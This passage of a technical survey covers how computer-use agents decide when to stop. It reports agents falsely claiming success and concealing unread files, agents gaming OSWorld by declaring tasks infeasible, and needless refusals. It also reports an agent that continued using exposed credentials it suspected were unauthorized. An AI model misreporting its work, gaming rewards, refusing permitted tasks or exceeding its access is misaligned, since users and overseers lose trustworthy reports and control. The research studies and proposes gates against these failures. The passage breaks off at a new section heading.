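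Web agents can also learn the wrong run length from their training examples. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained an agent on short exercises containing one or two basic operations. On the full tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, its median run fell from 40 steps to 8 because it ended tasks early. When the researchers removed the final `done` step from the training examples, the agent ran to the 40-step limit in 96% of attempts. Its success rate was 20.3% when trained with the `done` steps and 22.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the premature stops didn't teach the agent to combine the operations into a complete task.

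The agent must also be able to see the evidence for stopping. Yang and colleagues tried using hidden test results to choose the stop labels, but the agent couldn't learn to imitate them from what it had seen. A similar problem could arise in computer use if a database check places the stop label at the moment an order goes through, before the screen changes. The agent would then have to stop on one of two identical screens and continue on the other. It would be better to place the label after the confirmation appears, or to teach the agent to open the order page before stopping.

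An agent trained to imitate a stopping rule also learns the rule's mistakes, so it can stop too early if the rule does. In SWE-agent, where continued work was more useful, the trained agent cut costs by 56.9%, but its success rate fell by 3.2 points, about the same drop as with the stopping rule.

### Rewarding one decision at a time

Step-level rewards could teach timing more directly, because they compare possible actions on the same screen. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train web agents. The agent first collects screens by attempting tasks on live websites. For each screen, it then proposes several actions without carrying them out.

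A process reward model, which scores individual actions instead of finished attempts, marks each proposed action correct or incorrect. Its input is the task, the action history and a screenshot marked with the intended click. GRPO then updates the agent by comparing the proposed actions with one another. The updated agent visits the websites again and collects new screens.

This method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, from 27.5% to 42.4%. Imitating successful runs gave 29.7%, and rewarding actions that matched those in successful runs gave 34.7%. When He and colleagues restricted the process reward model to screens from successful runs, the figure was about 37%, so most of the method's advantage over action matching seems to come from learning from failed runs as well. A GPT-5 judge graded the final results, so they are subject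 to the errors described earlier. On Online-Mind2Web, however, the same model did slightly better with action matching.

*PRO-CUA* covers stopping only in a limited sense. Its stop action, `finished()`, is one of 11 actions the agent can propose. On a confirmation page, the agent might propose `finished()` in some samples and another click in others. If the reward model accepts the first and rejects the second, the update teaches the agent to stop there instead of clicking again. But if no sample contains `finished()`, the method has the same gap as Sahu and Pandey's reward-only training.

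The grading instructions are also poorly suited to judging when the agent should stop. Under them, the reward model should reject actions that miss their target, assume something that isn't on the screen, repeat earlier work or fail to advance the task. It might reject a premature `finished()` for assuming that the work is done, and a click after completion as redundant. But it doesn't have to confirm that every part of the task is complete before accepting `finished()`. The instructions also require an action to advance the task, which a correct stop arguably doesn't do.

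He and colleagues train only on screens from runs that the agent ended itself within the step limit, to avoid filling the data with near-identical screens from runs that got stuck. But this also removes every overrun that continued to the limit, the runs in which the agent most needs to learn to stop. The study reports only task success, so it doesn't show whether premature stops or overruns became less common.

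## The case for checking each claim of completion from outside

Training can make an agent more likely to issue `done()` on the right screen, but the agent still decides by itself which screen that is. With a completion gate, the agent can only propose stopping, and the gate decides whether to accept.

The main argument for a gate is that a mistake and the failure to notice it often have the same cause. On the LinkedIn replica, Sahu and Pandey's untrained agent clicked Send on an empty note because it believed it had already typed the text. The same false belief would probably have shaped its answer if someone had asked whether it was finished. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore never lets the agent certify its own work. A separate verifier must confirm from a fresh screenshot that the requested change happened and that protected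 fields still hold their old values.

Agents' own reports are unreliable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld. Extra reasoning didn't help, as a reasoning model had the highest rate of false success on a second benchmark, 79%, and tended to use its reasoning to justify stopping instead of checking the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. They left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

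Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, directly compared self-checking with outside checking in seven coding models. When an agent tried to finish, asking it to inspect its own changes raised its success rate on command-line tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A separate critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points, depending on the critic's instructions and what it could read. The critic was the same inexpensive model throughout, and it started in a fresh context and ran its own tests. The two of its four versions that could also read the record of the agent's run did best on the command-line tasks. In one task, an agent had tested its search pattern and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the fault.

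### A second look at the screen

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a desktop agent that checks completion in two stages. At the start, the agent writes one to three success criteria it can confirm on screen, such as a file name in a list. It reviews them at every step and may propose `done()` only when the screen satisfies all of them.

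A separate call to the same model then judges the proposal using the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. The judge needs direct visual evidence for every requirement, including confirmation that the agent saved a file or sent a message. If the judge approves but adds a phrase such as "not sure", the system treats the verdict as a rejection. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and continues working.

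In one run, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red. The agent changed one master slide and proposed `done()`, but the judge rejected this because the slide number was still gray and the file was unsaved. The agent looked up the procedure, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected its next proposal because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the result only after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

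The table shows what happened on 361 OSWorld tasks when Han and colleagues removed both stages.

| Agent's model | Step limit | Success with checks | Success without | False successes with checks | False successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.7% | 68.8% | 91 | 105 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71.1% | 68.5% | 86 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.8% | 67.3% | 100 | 102 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.1% | 66.0% | 72 | 97 |
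| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43.2% | about 54.5% | 28 | 63 |

The checks reduced false successes in every row, but they helped Gemini 3 Flash complete more tasks only when it had 100 steps. With fewer steps, the extra work after a rejection often used up the steps it had left. The step limit isn't the only factor, since the checks raised the same model's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% with 50 steps on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks.

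Even with the checks and 100 steps, over 86% of each model's failures ended in a false claim of success. One likely reason is that the judge is the same model as the agent, so it can misread the screen in the same way despite its stricter instructions.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested a simpler check on 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in macOS applications. A separate model uses only the task and the final screenshot to judge whether the task is done, and gives a reason. If it judges that the task is not done, the agent gets the reason and tries once more from where it left off.

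The judges were right in only 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the judge and the agent. Even so, one retry raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, so an agent that completed 40% of tasks would complete about 51%. Sumyk and Kosovan didn't compare this with a retry where the agent was given no reason, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

That comparison matters because extra work can help on its own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule that rejected the agent's attempt to finish without judging its work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the best version of this rule raised the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best critic. The critic's main advantage there was that it added at most 4% to the cost of a run, while blanket rejection added 48% to 56%.

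*AgentProofBench* (2026) sets out a suitable comparison for web agents, using four runs from the same saved state. The first ends when the agent says it is finished, and the second always gets two more phases of work. The other two get more work only if a gate rejects the result. The gate is a program in one and a model in the other. A gate's judgement adds value only if its runs do better than the run that always continues, or do equally well with less work.

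### Requiring every sample to agree

Feedback is useful only if the agent can act on it, and small models often can't. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) built a verifier in the style of VLAA-GUI for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run locally. The agent proposed DONE again after 73.4% of rejections. Its success rate was 34.2% with the verifier and 35.3% without it.

When the agent proposes DONE, CANDID checks the proposal without written feedback, by sampling four more actions from the same model on the same screen. The task ends only if all four are also DONE. Otherwise, the system discards every DONE and carries out one of the remaining actions. In one run, the agent wrote an email and proposed to stop before sending it, but it continued because some of the samples differed.

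The table compares this rule with majority voting for OpenCUA-7B, averaged over repeated runs of 361 tasks with a limit of 100 steps.

| Rule for stopping | Success rate | False successes | Runs that hit the step limit | Stops redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal ends the task | 26.1% | 241 | 19 | none |
| Majority agrees | 27.2% | 232 | 29 | 5.5% |
| All agree | 30.6% | 172 | 65 | 49.9% |

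Majority voting does so little because it rarely overrules a model that is biased towards stopping. Suppose the model proposes DONE, and each of four extra samples independently has an 80% chance of also being DONE. All four will agree with the original proposal in 41% of cases, but at least three of the five proposals will be DONE in 97%.

Unanimity reduced false successes by about 70, but it increased completed tasks by only about 16. About 45 more runs hit the step limit. This may still be better for the user, because an agent that runs out of steps at least doesn't claim to have succeeded.

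CANDID is only partly an outside check, because every sample comes from the model that made the first proposal. If the model consistently misreads a screen, all five proposals will be wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B's samples agreed on DONE 88% of the time, so Lee and Choi didn't use the rule for that model.

### A gate for an agent trained to stop

Sahu and Pandey propose using their completion verifier to block the premature stops that appeared after distillation. Training teaches the agent to stop, and the verifier is meant to correct the timing.

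The evidence for this combination is thin. The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in all three cases in one completion test. Another test used 16 frames, only two of which showed a finished task. Claude recognised both. GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model each recognised one, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recognised neither.

No model accepted any of the 14 unfinished frames. But a verifier that wrongly accepts 19% of unfinished frames would still reject all 14 about one time in twenty, so this test can't establish that the false acceptance rate is low. Sahu and Pandey also don't compare complete runs with and without the gate.

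Using one model as both teacher and gate creates a further problem. If Claude mistakes a certain screen for a completed task, it will teach the agent to stop there and then approve the stop. A different model, or a check of the site's database, would be a more independent gate.

### Evidence for every claim

The gates described so far rely on a model to judge whether the task looks finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent must support each part of its answer with recorded evidence that an ordinary program can check.

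The method uses three records. A trusted contract, which the agent can't write or change, lists the required answers, which people, products or dates they must cover, and which calculations are allowed. An evidence ledger stores a receipt for every tool call, with the returned value, its source and whether the call succeeded. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate that gives each answer, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

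Suppose the task is to find how much a shop's sales rose from February to March. The ledger holds receipts for 4,000 in February and 5,200 in March. The certificate lists the answer (1,200), both receipts and the calculation (subtraction). The program first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger, then checks the claim and repeats the subtraction. The table shows how the program would catch different faults.

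| Fault in the certificate | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| It gives no answer | A required claim is missing |
| It cites a failed query, or one that never ran | The evidence is invalid |
| Its March figure is for another shop | The evidence has the wrong scope |
| It averages the two figures | The contract doesn't allow that calculation |
| It gives the answer as 2,100 | The replayed calculation gives 1,200 |

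The rule is fail-closed, meaning the task continues unless every check passes. An internal error in the checking program also counts as a rejection. The agent receives codes for the failed checks and can gather more evidence or correct its certificate.

Liu tested the method on 22 tasks, starting each three times from a state with enough evidence to finish and three times from a state where something was missing or wrong. This gave 66 complete and 66 incomplete starts. The comparison controller used a simpler critic and allowed one recovery attempt when the agent was stuck. The full-trace critic was a language model that read the whole record.

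| Stopping rule | Premature stops, 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, all 132 runs | Complete starts refused, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Comparison controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

Evidence-carrying termination eliminated premature stops without reducing supported completions. Supported completions rose from 92 to 97, but the increase could be due to chance. In the other 35 runs, the agent didn't reach a supported answer within its budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

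A separate test showed which checks mattered by removing them individually. Without the check for required answers, the program accepted all 36 certificates that left one out. Without the replay, it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Without the scope check, it accepted 12 of 36. Without the check for forged receipts, it accepted none, because other checks caught them.

Most of the faults in these tests closely match the checks, which favours the method. On three types of fault that Liu added for the main experiment, the method still never stopped prematurely in 18 runs, while the controller did so six times.

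These were synthetic tool-use tasks with a trusted contract, and each tool returned a labelled value that the program could store as a receipt. A computer-use agent mostly gets screenshots, which a model would have to interpret before a program could check anything. Someone must also write the contract, which is much the same work as writing a state check, and if the contract omits a requirement, an answer that ignores it will pass.

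The method would be easiest to adapt to software that reports its own changes, as CUA-Gym's mock applications do. For the logo order, the contract could require exactly one new order for the Basic package, and the agent would have to cite the order record before stopping.

### When a gate refuses finished work

The full-trace critic shows the danger of a gate that is too strict. It refused completion in 21 of the 66 runs that already had enough evidence to finish, and it had the fewest supported completions of the four rules. In Liu's tasks, a wrong refusal mostly wasted effort. On a shopping site, an agent told that its order is incomplete may place a second one, which is the kind of overrun that stopping is meant to prevent.

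CANDID's rule forces the agent to take a different action unless all four extra samples also choose DONE, which is risky when the task is already finished. If each sample independently chooses DONE 95% of the time on a finished task, all four will agree only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the agent will act on work that was already complete.

In Lee and Choi's analysis of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the agent proposed to stop in 132 tasks that eventually succeeded, and the gate redirected a stop in 18 of them. It also redirected a stop in 67 tasks that failed. Lee and Choi don't show how many of these stops were right, because they judge the gate only by whether the task eventually succeeded. If the gate redirected a correct stop and the agent then spoiled the finished task, the redirection could count in the gate's favour.

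On its second test set, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failed runs and rejected 31% of successful ones. Suppose an agent has finished 60 of 100 tasks when it first proposes to stop, and the verifier must approve each stop. At those error rates, the verifier would accept about 41 of the finished tasks and 3 of the unfinished ones. About 7% of the accepted tasks would be failures, compared with 40% without the check, but the agent would have to keep working on about 19 tasks it had already finished.

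After rejecting an agent's claim of completion, asking it for evidence is therefore safer than asking it for more work. For example, the agent can open the order page to show that an order exists, without placing another.

### Asking until the gate agrees

An agent that can propose to stop again after each rejection gets several chances to pass a bad result. If the gate accepts a share *a* of premature proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals passes is

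1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At a false acceptance rate of 8%, five premature proposals give 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%.

| Premature proposals | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |

This is a realistic concern for agents like Lee and Choi's, which usually proposed DONE again after a rejection. But five proposals are rarely independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes this point about repeated checks of the same answer. If the screen hasn't changed, a judge that rejected it once will probably reject it again for the same reason, and the true figure will be closer to 8% than to 34%. The 34% figure, which assumes independence, fits better when the agent changes something between proposals, so the judge sees a new screen each time.

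Difficult tasks make false positives more likely. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar effect when models made repeated attempts at programming problems and unit tests selected the answers. The easy problems passed within a few attempts, and false positives were more likely among the harder ones that remained. Similarly, when a gate checks each proposal to stop, the agents that keep proposing will often be those that can't do the task.

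Repeated proposals also give a finished task another chance to pass if the gate wrongly rejects it, provided the agent hasn't damaged the work since. A sensible rule would allow only a few proposals and require new evidence before each one.

### When the gate makes the same mistake

A gate can be separate from the agent and still accept its errors. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives its gate only the user's instruction and access to the computer. The gate reads saved files and application data, never sees the agent's account of its work, and can send the agent back to work up to three times. One example of the kind of error it catches is a calendar import that left only 8 of the 14 events in the saved calendar.

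On OSWorld 2.0, the full system completed 26.9% of tasks, compared with 23.1% without the gate. The gate passed 28 of the 29 successful tasks that reached it, but it also passed 68 of the 76 unsuccessful ones.

Most of these errors were wrong values or misread instructions. If an instruction is easy to misread, the gate may misread it as the agent did, calculate the same wrong figure and find it in the file. Hiding the agent's explanation keeps it from influencing the gate, but doesn't help the gate interpret the task correctly. It might help to use a different model, or a contract written in advance by someone who knows the right answer.

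### Paying at run time or during training

A gate adds overhead to every task for as long as the agent is in use, and the amount varies widely. CANDID increased the time per task by 10% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a figure that includes its separate mechanism for escaping loops. Evidence-carrying termination used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the comparison controller, which cost about a quarter of a cent extra.

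VLAA-GUI's checks took much more compute. On 60 tasks, adding them to a basic agent raised the average number of model calls per task from about 28 to at least 89, while success rose only from 65.1% to 67.2%. Much of the increase in calls came from longer runs, which averaged 27 actions instead of 17.

Training costs more at the start, but a trained agent can stop without an extra call to a judge. The 51,200 verdicts in the modest training run described earlier would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8, or about 8 cents each. A gate that called the same judge once per task would reach that cost after 51,200 tasks, or after 25,600 if the agent usually proposed to stop twice per task. These figures leave out the computing cost of training, which would raise the break-even point.

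A gate therefore makes more sense for an agent that does a few tasks with serious consequences, while training suits one that does many routine tasks. Training can also make a gate safer and reduce the checking it has to do. If training cuts premature proposals on a difficult task from five to one, the gate has four fewer to check, and the chance of a false success in the calculation above falls from 34% to 8%.

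## When the right move is to stop without finishing

Suppose the user asks for the Basic logo package, but the seller no longer offers it. The agent could buy a more expensive package, keep searching until it reaches the step limit, or stop and tell the user. Most people would want it to stop and tell them. But a state check that looks for one Basic order finds none in any of the three cases, so stopping with an honest report scores 0, the same as the other two.

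Developers disagree about whether cases like this should count as the right point to stop. Some think an agent should stop when the task is complete, and that developers should give it only tasks it can complete. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark that reuses many of OSWorld's tasks, removed the infeasible ones because they were ambiguous or had indirect solutions that were hard to grade. Others think an agent should also stop when a task is impossible or contradictory, when the agent lacks necessary information, or when the next step needs the user's permission.

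Many training pipelines reflect the narrower view by default. *UI-Mate* requires a check to return 0 on the initial state and 1 on a finished one. An impossible task can't meet this requirement, because it has no finished state and the best ending may leave the initial state unchanged. CUA-Gym's filter also drops every task that Claude never solves.

### What a completion reward teaches

A pure completion reward never makes refusing more likely. Attempts at an impossible task should all score 0, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. On a feasible task, a refusal scores below any successful attempt, so training makes refusing less likely.

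Verifier errors make this worse. If the agent invents a result in one attempt at the impossible task and a judge accepts it, GRPO reinforces that attempt and penalizes the others, including any in which the agent correctly reported the problem.

A check can also wrongly pass an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, some requests should leave the database unchanged, and the checks can't distinguish a justified refusal from an agent that did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks.

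### How OSWorld grades a declared failure

OSWorld rewards the agent for recognizing an impossible task. Xie and colleagues included 30 such tasks among the benchmark's 369 (8.1%), which require features that the software has dropped or that users only imagined.

| Task | What the agent does | Completion-only reward | OSWorld reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Completes it | 1 | 1 |
| Feasible | Issues FAIL | 0 | 0 |
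| Infeasible | Claims success | 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible | Issues FAIL | 0 | 1 |

The reward depends only on the declaration, so an agent can earn it without investigating first. An agent that immediately issued FAIL on every task would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. They noticed that some agents, such as Gemini-Pro working from screenshots, gave up easily and gained undeserved credit.

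Current agents score far higher, but the incentive remains on tasks they find hard. Let p be the chance that a task is infeasible, and s the chance that the agent will complete it if it is feasible. Issuing FAIL earns p on average, and continuing earns (1 − p) × s. Declaring failure therefore pays when

p ÷ (1 − p) > s

If the agent knows only the overall share of infeasible tasks, the left side is 30 ÷ 339, or about 0.09. It gains by refusing any kind of task that it expects to complete less than 9% of the time. Once it is stuck, s is close to 0, and it loses nothing by declaring failure.

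Suppose an agent completes 60% of the feasible tasks and runs to the step limit on everything else. It completes about 203 tasks and scores 55%. If it instead issued FAIL whenever it got stuck, it would also get credit for the 30 infeasible tasks and score 63%. But 136 of its 166 FAIL declarations would tell the user that a feasible task was impossible.

A penalty w for wrongly declaring failure changes the condition to p ÷ (1 − p) > s + w. With w at 0.5, a stuck agent should issue FAIL only if p is above one third. But the penalty also discourages the agent from admitting it is stuck. A separate ending for "I couldn't do this", which doesn't claim that nobody could, would help.

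The labels are sometimes wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the team behind OSWorld, describes a task that asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The team had marked it infeasible, but agents found an extension that could do it. Another task asks the agent to turn off Bluetooth on a computer where it is already unavailable, so an agent could reasonably report either that it succeeded or that the task is impossible.

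The opposite problem also occurs. In a review of OSWorld, Epoch AI found a task that refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list", but could not work out which list it meant. An agent could reasonably stop and ask. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that no automated process systematically checks whether OSWorld's tasks are feasible. These errors support *OS-MAP*'s concern about grading, but better labels would address that concern without excluding impossible tasks.

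### Instructions that contradict themselves or the screen

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when an instruction makes no sense. They took feasible instructions from existing collections of phone tasks and had AI models rewrite each one to contain a single conflict. Some rewritten instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file. Others contradict the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the agent should end the task and report failure.

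The test set has 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that contradict the screen. Each instruction tests a single action. The table shows how often the models chose the right action.

| Model | Added help | Feasible | Contradicts itself | Contradicts the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
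| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | none | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

Without help, the agents usually acted as if the instruction made sense. Sometimes they mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and acted anyway. A prompt that told them to check the instruction first made a large difference for GPT-5 but almost none for UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a model specialized for operating software.

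The researchers' own method, ConflictGuard, combines this prompt with steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. It doesn't retrain the model. Using 300 pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions for each type of conflict, the researchers found a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the two. They also found a direction that separates ending the task from carrying on with a click. At run time, the method computes

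h′ = h + m × α × v

Here h is the model's activation, v is the direction towards ending the task, and α sets the strength of the push. The switch m is 1 if the activation resembles either conflict pattern closely enough, and 0 otherwise.

Across five open models, ConflictGuard raised average success on conflicting instructions from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on feasible ones fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The switch is needed to keep that drop small. When the researchers steered UI-TARS-1.5-7B at every step, its success on feasible instructions fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

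Almost half of the test instructions contain a conflict, which probably overstates how often users make such mistakes. The method gains about 52 points on conflicting instructions and loses 2.6 on feasible ones, so it would reduce the total number of correct actions if fewer than about 5% of instructions contained a conflict. It could still be worth using if acting on a conflicting instruction does more harm than failing a feasible one.

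Huang and colleagues also ran a small test of complete tasks, 50 feasible and 50 in which the conflict appeared only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of the conflicts without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. Judging by its overall scores, success on the feasible tasks barely changed, from 50% to 48%.

### Removing the tool that a task needs

An instruction can also be sensible but impossible to carry out with the tools available. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) creates such tasks automatically with a pipeline called FeasiGen. Its agents call programming tools instead of operating a screen, so each task comes with a fixed list of tools.

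FeasiGen creates infeasible tasks by removing tools from existing ones. Three strong models attempt each original task, and FeasiGen removes the tools that appear in every successful run. For example, if every successful run of a purchase uses a payment tool, the new version has no payment tool. This produced 1,036 new tasks from 2,327 originals. Two people independently checked a sample of 283, resolved their disagreements, and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In over half of the remaining 15, another tool could do a removed tool's job.

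Cheng and colleagues told every model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it, and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Depending on the model, a run that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as one that stopped.

Separating planning from execution made models much better at stopping on infeasible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of these tasks when it worked alone, but the rate fell to 2.6% when it only made the plan and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. A planner has to list the necessary capabilities before execution starts, which probably exposes the missing tool. But Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often the pairs would refuse feasible ones.

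Cheng and colleagues also report that models often gave correct answers without the critical tools, perhaps because they had memorized the answers. For every model, the published count of these answers matches the number of runs that continued, so the counts don't show how many of those runs were correct.

This method would be harder to use for computer-use agents, because removing a menu item doesn't make a task impossible if the agent can use a keyboard shortcut, the terminal or an extension, as the VS Code task showed.

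### Knowing that a task is blocked and acting on it

An agent may recognize an obstacle and still carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents carried on separately from whether they recognized the obstacle. They changed feasible command-line and retail tasks so that the agent could no longer properly complete them. In one task, the user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

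To pass, the agent must identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the correct reason. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 command-line tasks (84.4%) but passed only 26 (40.6%). Agents that identified the obstacle and continued anyway don't account for the whole gap, because a run could also fail by abandoning the task for the wrong stated reason.

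Chen and colleagues then kept the model fixed and searched for a better harness (the prompts and control program around the model). One search rewarded the agent only for correctly abandoning tasks, and it raised the pass rate from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used in the search. Another search also rewarded the agent for completing feasible tasks.

The cost of rewarding only abandonment appeared on new retail tasks.

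| Harness | Blocked tasks passed | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Rewarded only for abandonment | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Rewarded for both | 31.3% | 59.4% |

The abandonment-only harness completed half as many feasible tasks and handled no more blocked ones. Rewarding both completion and abandonment preserved success on feasible tasks. It also produced a small gain on blocked tasks, but that could be chance, since there were only 32 tasks of each kind and one run per task.

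The two searches also show that better judgments of feasibility don't guarantee better actions. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability that each retail task was feasible, the harnesses from both searches separated feasible tasks from blocked ones about equally well, and better than the original harness did. Yet one completed twice as many feasible tasks as the other.

The hardest obstacles were those that appeared only after the agent had started work. In some retail tasks, for example, the agent learns that an order belongs to someone else only after opening the record. On 11 new tasks of this kind, all three harnesses scored 0, even when they didn't have to give the right reason. Computer-use agents face this problem often, because they may reach a login page or find that a product is unavailable only after many clicks.

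Asking an agent to reconsider can help, but it also causes some needless refusals. In the retail tasks, one neutral challenge corrected 57.9% of wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed only 2.5% of correct ones. The challenge led the agent to abandon 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had judged correctly.

### Handing control back to the user

Often the task is possible, but the agent needs something only the user can supply. Fara-1.5 has a separate action for this, `ask_user_question`, which pauses the task instead of ending it. Awadallah and colleagues use the term "critical points" for the moments when an agent should take this action.

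Their third filter for training runs, after correctness and efficiency, covers these moments. A model judge reads the request and the pages the agent visited, then decides whether the user has authorized any irreversible action, whether they have given all the details of the task, and whether they have given all the necessary personal information. The three yes-or-no answers produce eight combinations, four of which appear below.

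| Request | What is missing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | details, personal information, permission | Ask for each required field, then ask before submitting |
| Book a Standard room for given dates | personal information, permission | Fill in the dates, ask for the rest, then ask before submitting |
| Register for a named workshop, with contact details | permission | Fill in everything, then ask before submitting |
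| Send a contact form, with all details and permission to submit | nothing | Submit without pausing |

The filter rejects any run in which the agent crosses a critical point without approval. In the runs that pass, a simulated user answers the agent's questions. Fara-1.5 learns when to ask and how to continue after an answer by imitating these runs. Its predecessor, Fara-7B, learned never to go past a critical point, so it would stop before a payment even if the user wanted it to pay.

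On live websites, the simulated user may answer only harmless questions, such as which filter or product the user prefers. If the agent asks about a real purchase or login, the system stops and discards the run. Examples of the agent getting approval and then buying something must therefore come from the synthetic websites.

Most automated tests have no user for the agent to ask. In Fara-1.5's browser tests, the agent gets the same reply to every question, an instruction to continue without inventing anything or crossing a critical point. WebTailBench v1.5, Microsoft's own set of web tasks, counts stopping at a critical point as a success if the agent lacks information it needs to finish properly. The original version penalized agents for stopping at a customer-details page, even if continuing meant inventing the details. The Universal Verifier's outcome verdict is stricter because it fails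 a blocked task even when the agent handled it well.

These tests can reward an agent for stopping in the right place, but not for asking a useful question. The OSWorld instructions in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) forbid the agent to stop and request more information, though it can still declare a task infeasible.

### Needless refusal and harmful persistence

Refusing a feasible task leaves it undone, and GPT-4's needless refusals on WebArena show that this can happen often. Persisting with an impossible task usually just wastes time and tokens, but it can do much more damage. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent acknowledged that its proposed use of exposed credentials might be unauthorized, yet the activity continued.

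Asking is often the best compromise because it costs less than either mistake. An agent should ask when

chance of a mistake × harm it would do > cost of interrupting the user

If there is a 2% chance that the user doesn't want a non-refundable $300 flight, the expected loss is $6, which justifies a short question. The same doubt about a search filter doesn't justify one, because the user can change the filter back in seconds. An agent that asks about everything also teaches its user to approve requests without reading them.

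The earlier stopping rule also applies here if we count possible harm as a downside of continuing. It supports the broader view of stopping, as long as the agent looks for reasonable alternatives before it calls a task impossible.

### What a fair test needs

The proportion of infeasible tasks can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent handles 90% of infeasible tasks and 60% of feasible ones, while another handles 40% and 70%, respectively. If half the tasks are infeasible, the first agent scores higher overall, 75% to 55%. If only 5% are infeasible, the second scores higher, 68.5% to 61.5%.

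A fair test should therefore report the two rates separately. An even split between feasible and infeasible tasks is a sensible default, and a developer can then weight the results by how often users make impossible requests. OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If an agent passes half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 tasks.

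The best design pairs a feasible task with an infeasible one that has the same goal, so the agent can't identify the impossible request from its wording. In *HERA* (2026), the two versions differ only in a specified change to the environment. *HERA* runs a reference solution on the feasible version, then checks whether any permitted alternative could still complete the infeasible one. It doesn't treat a model's failure as proof that a task is impossible.

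Some obstacles should appear late in the task, and the agent should have to give the right reason for stopping. Tests where information or permission is missing also need a simulated user who can answer, approve or refuse.

Training needs a similar mix, but the agent must also be able to complete the feasible versions some of the time. If every attempt at a feasible task fails, refusing scores no worse than trying, so the agent may learn to refuse difficult tasks along with impossible ones.

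## How much verifier error training can tolerate

Every verifier described so far makes mistakes, but an agent can often learn despite them. The amount of error that training can tolerate depends more on whether the agent can learn a pattern in the mistakes than on how often the verifier makes them.

### What random errors do to the reward

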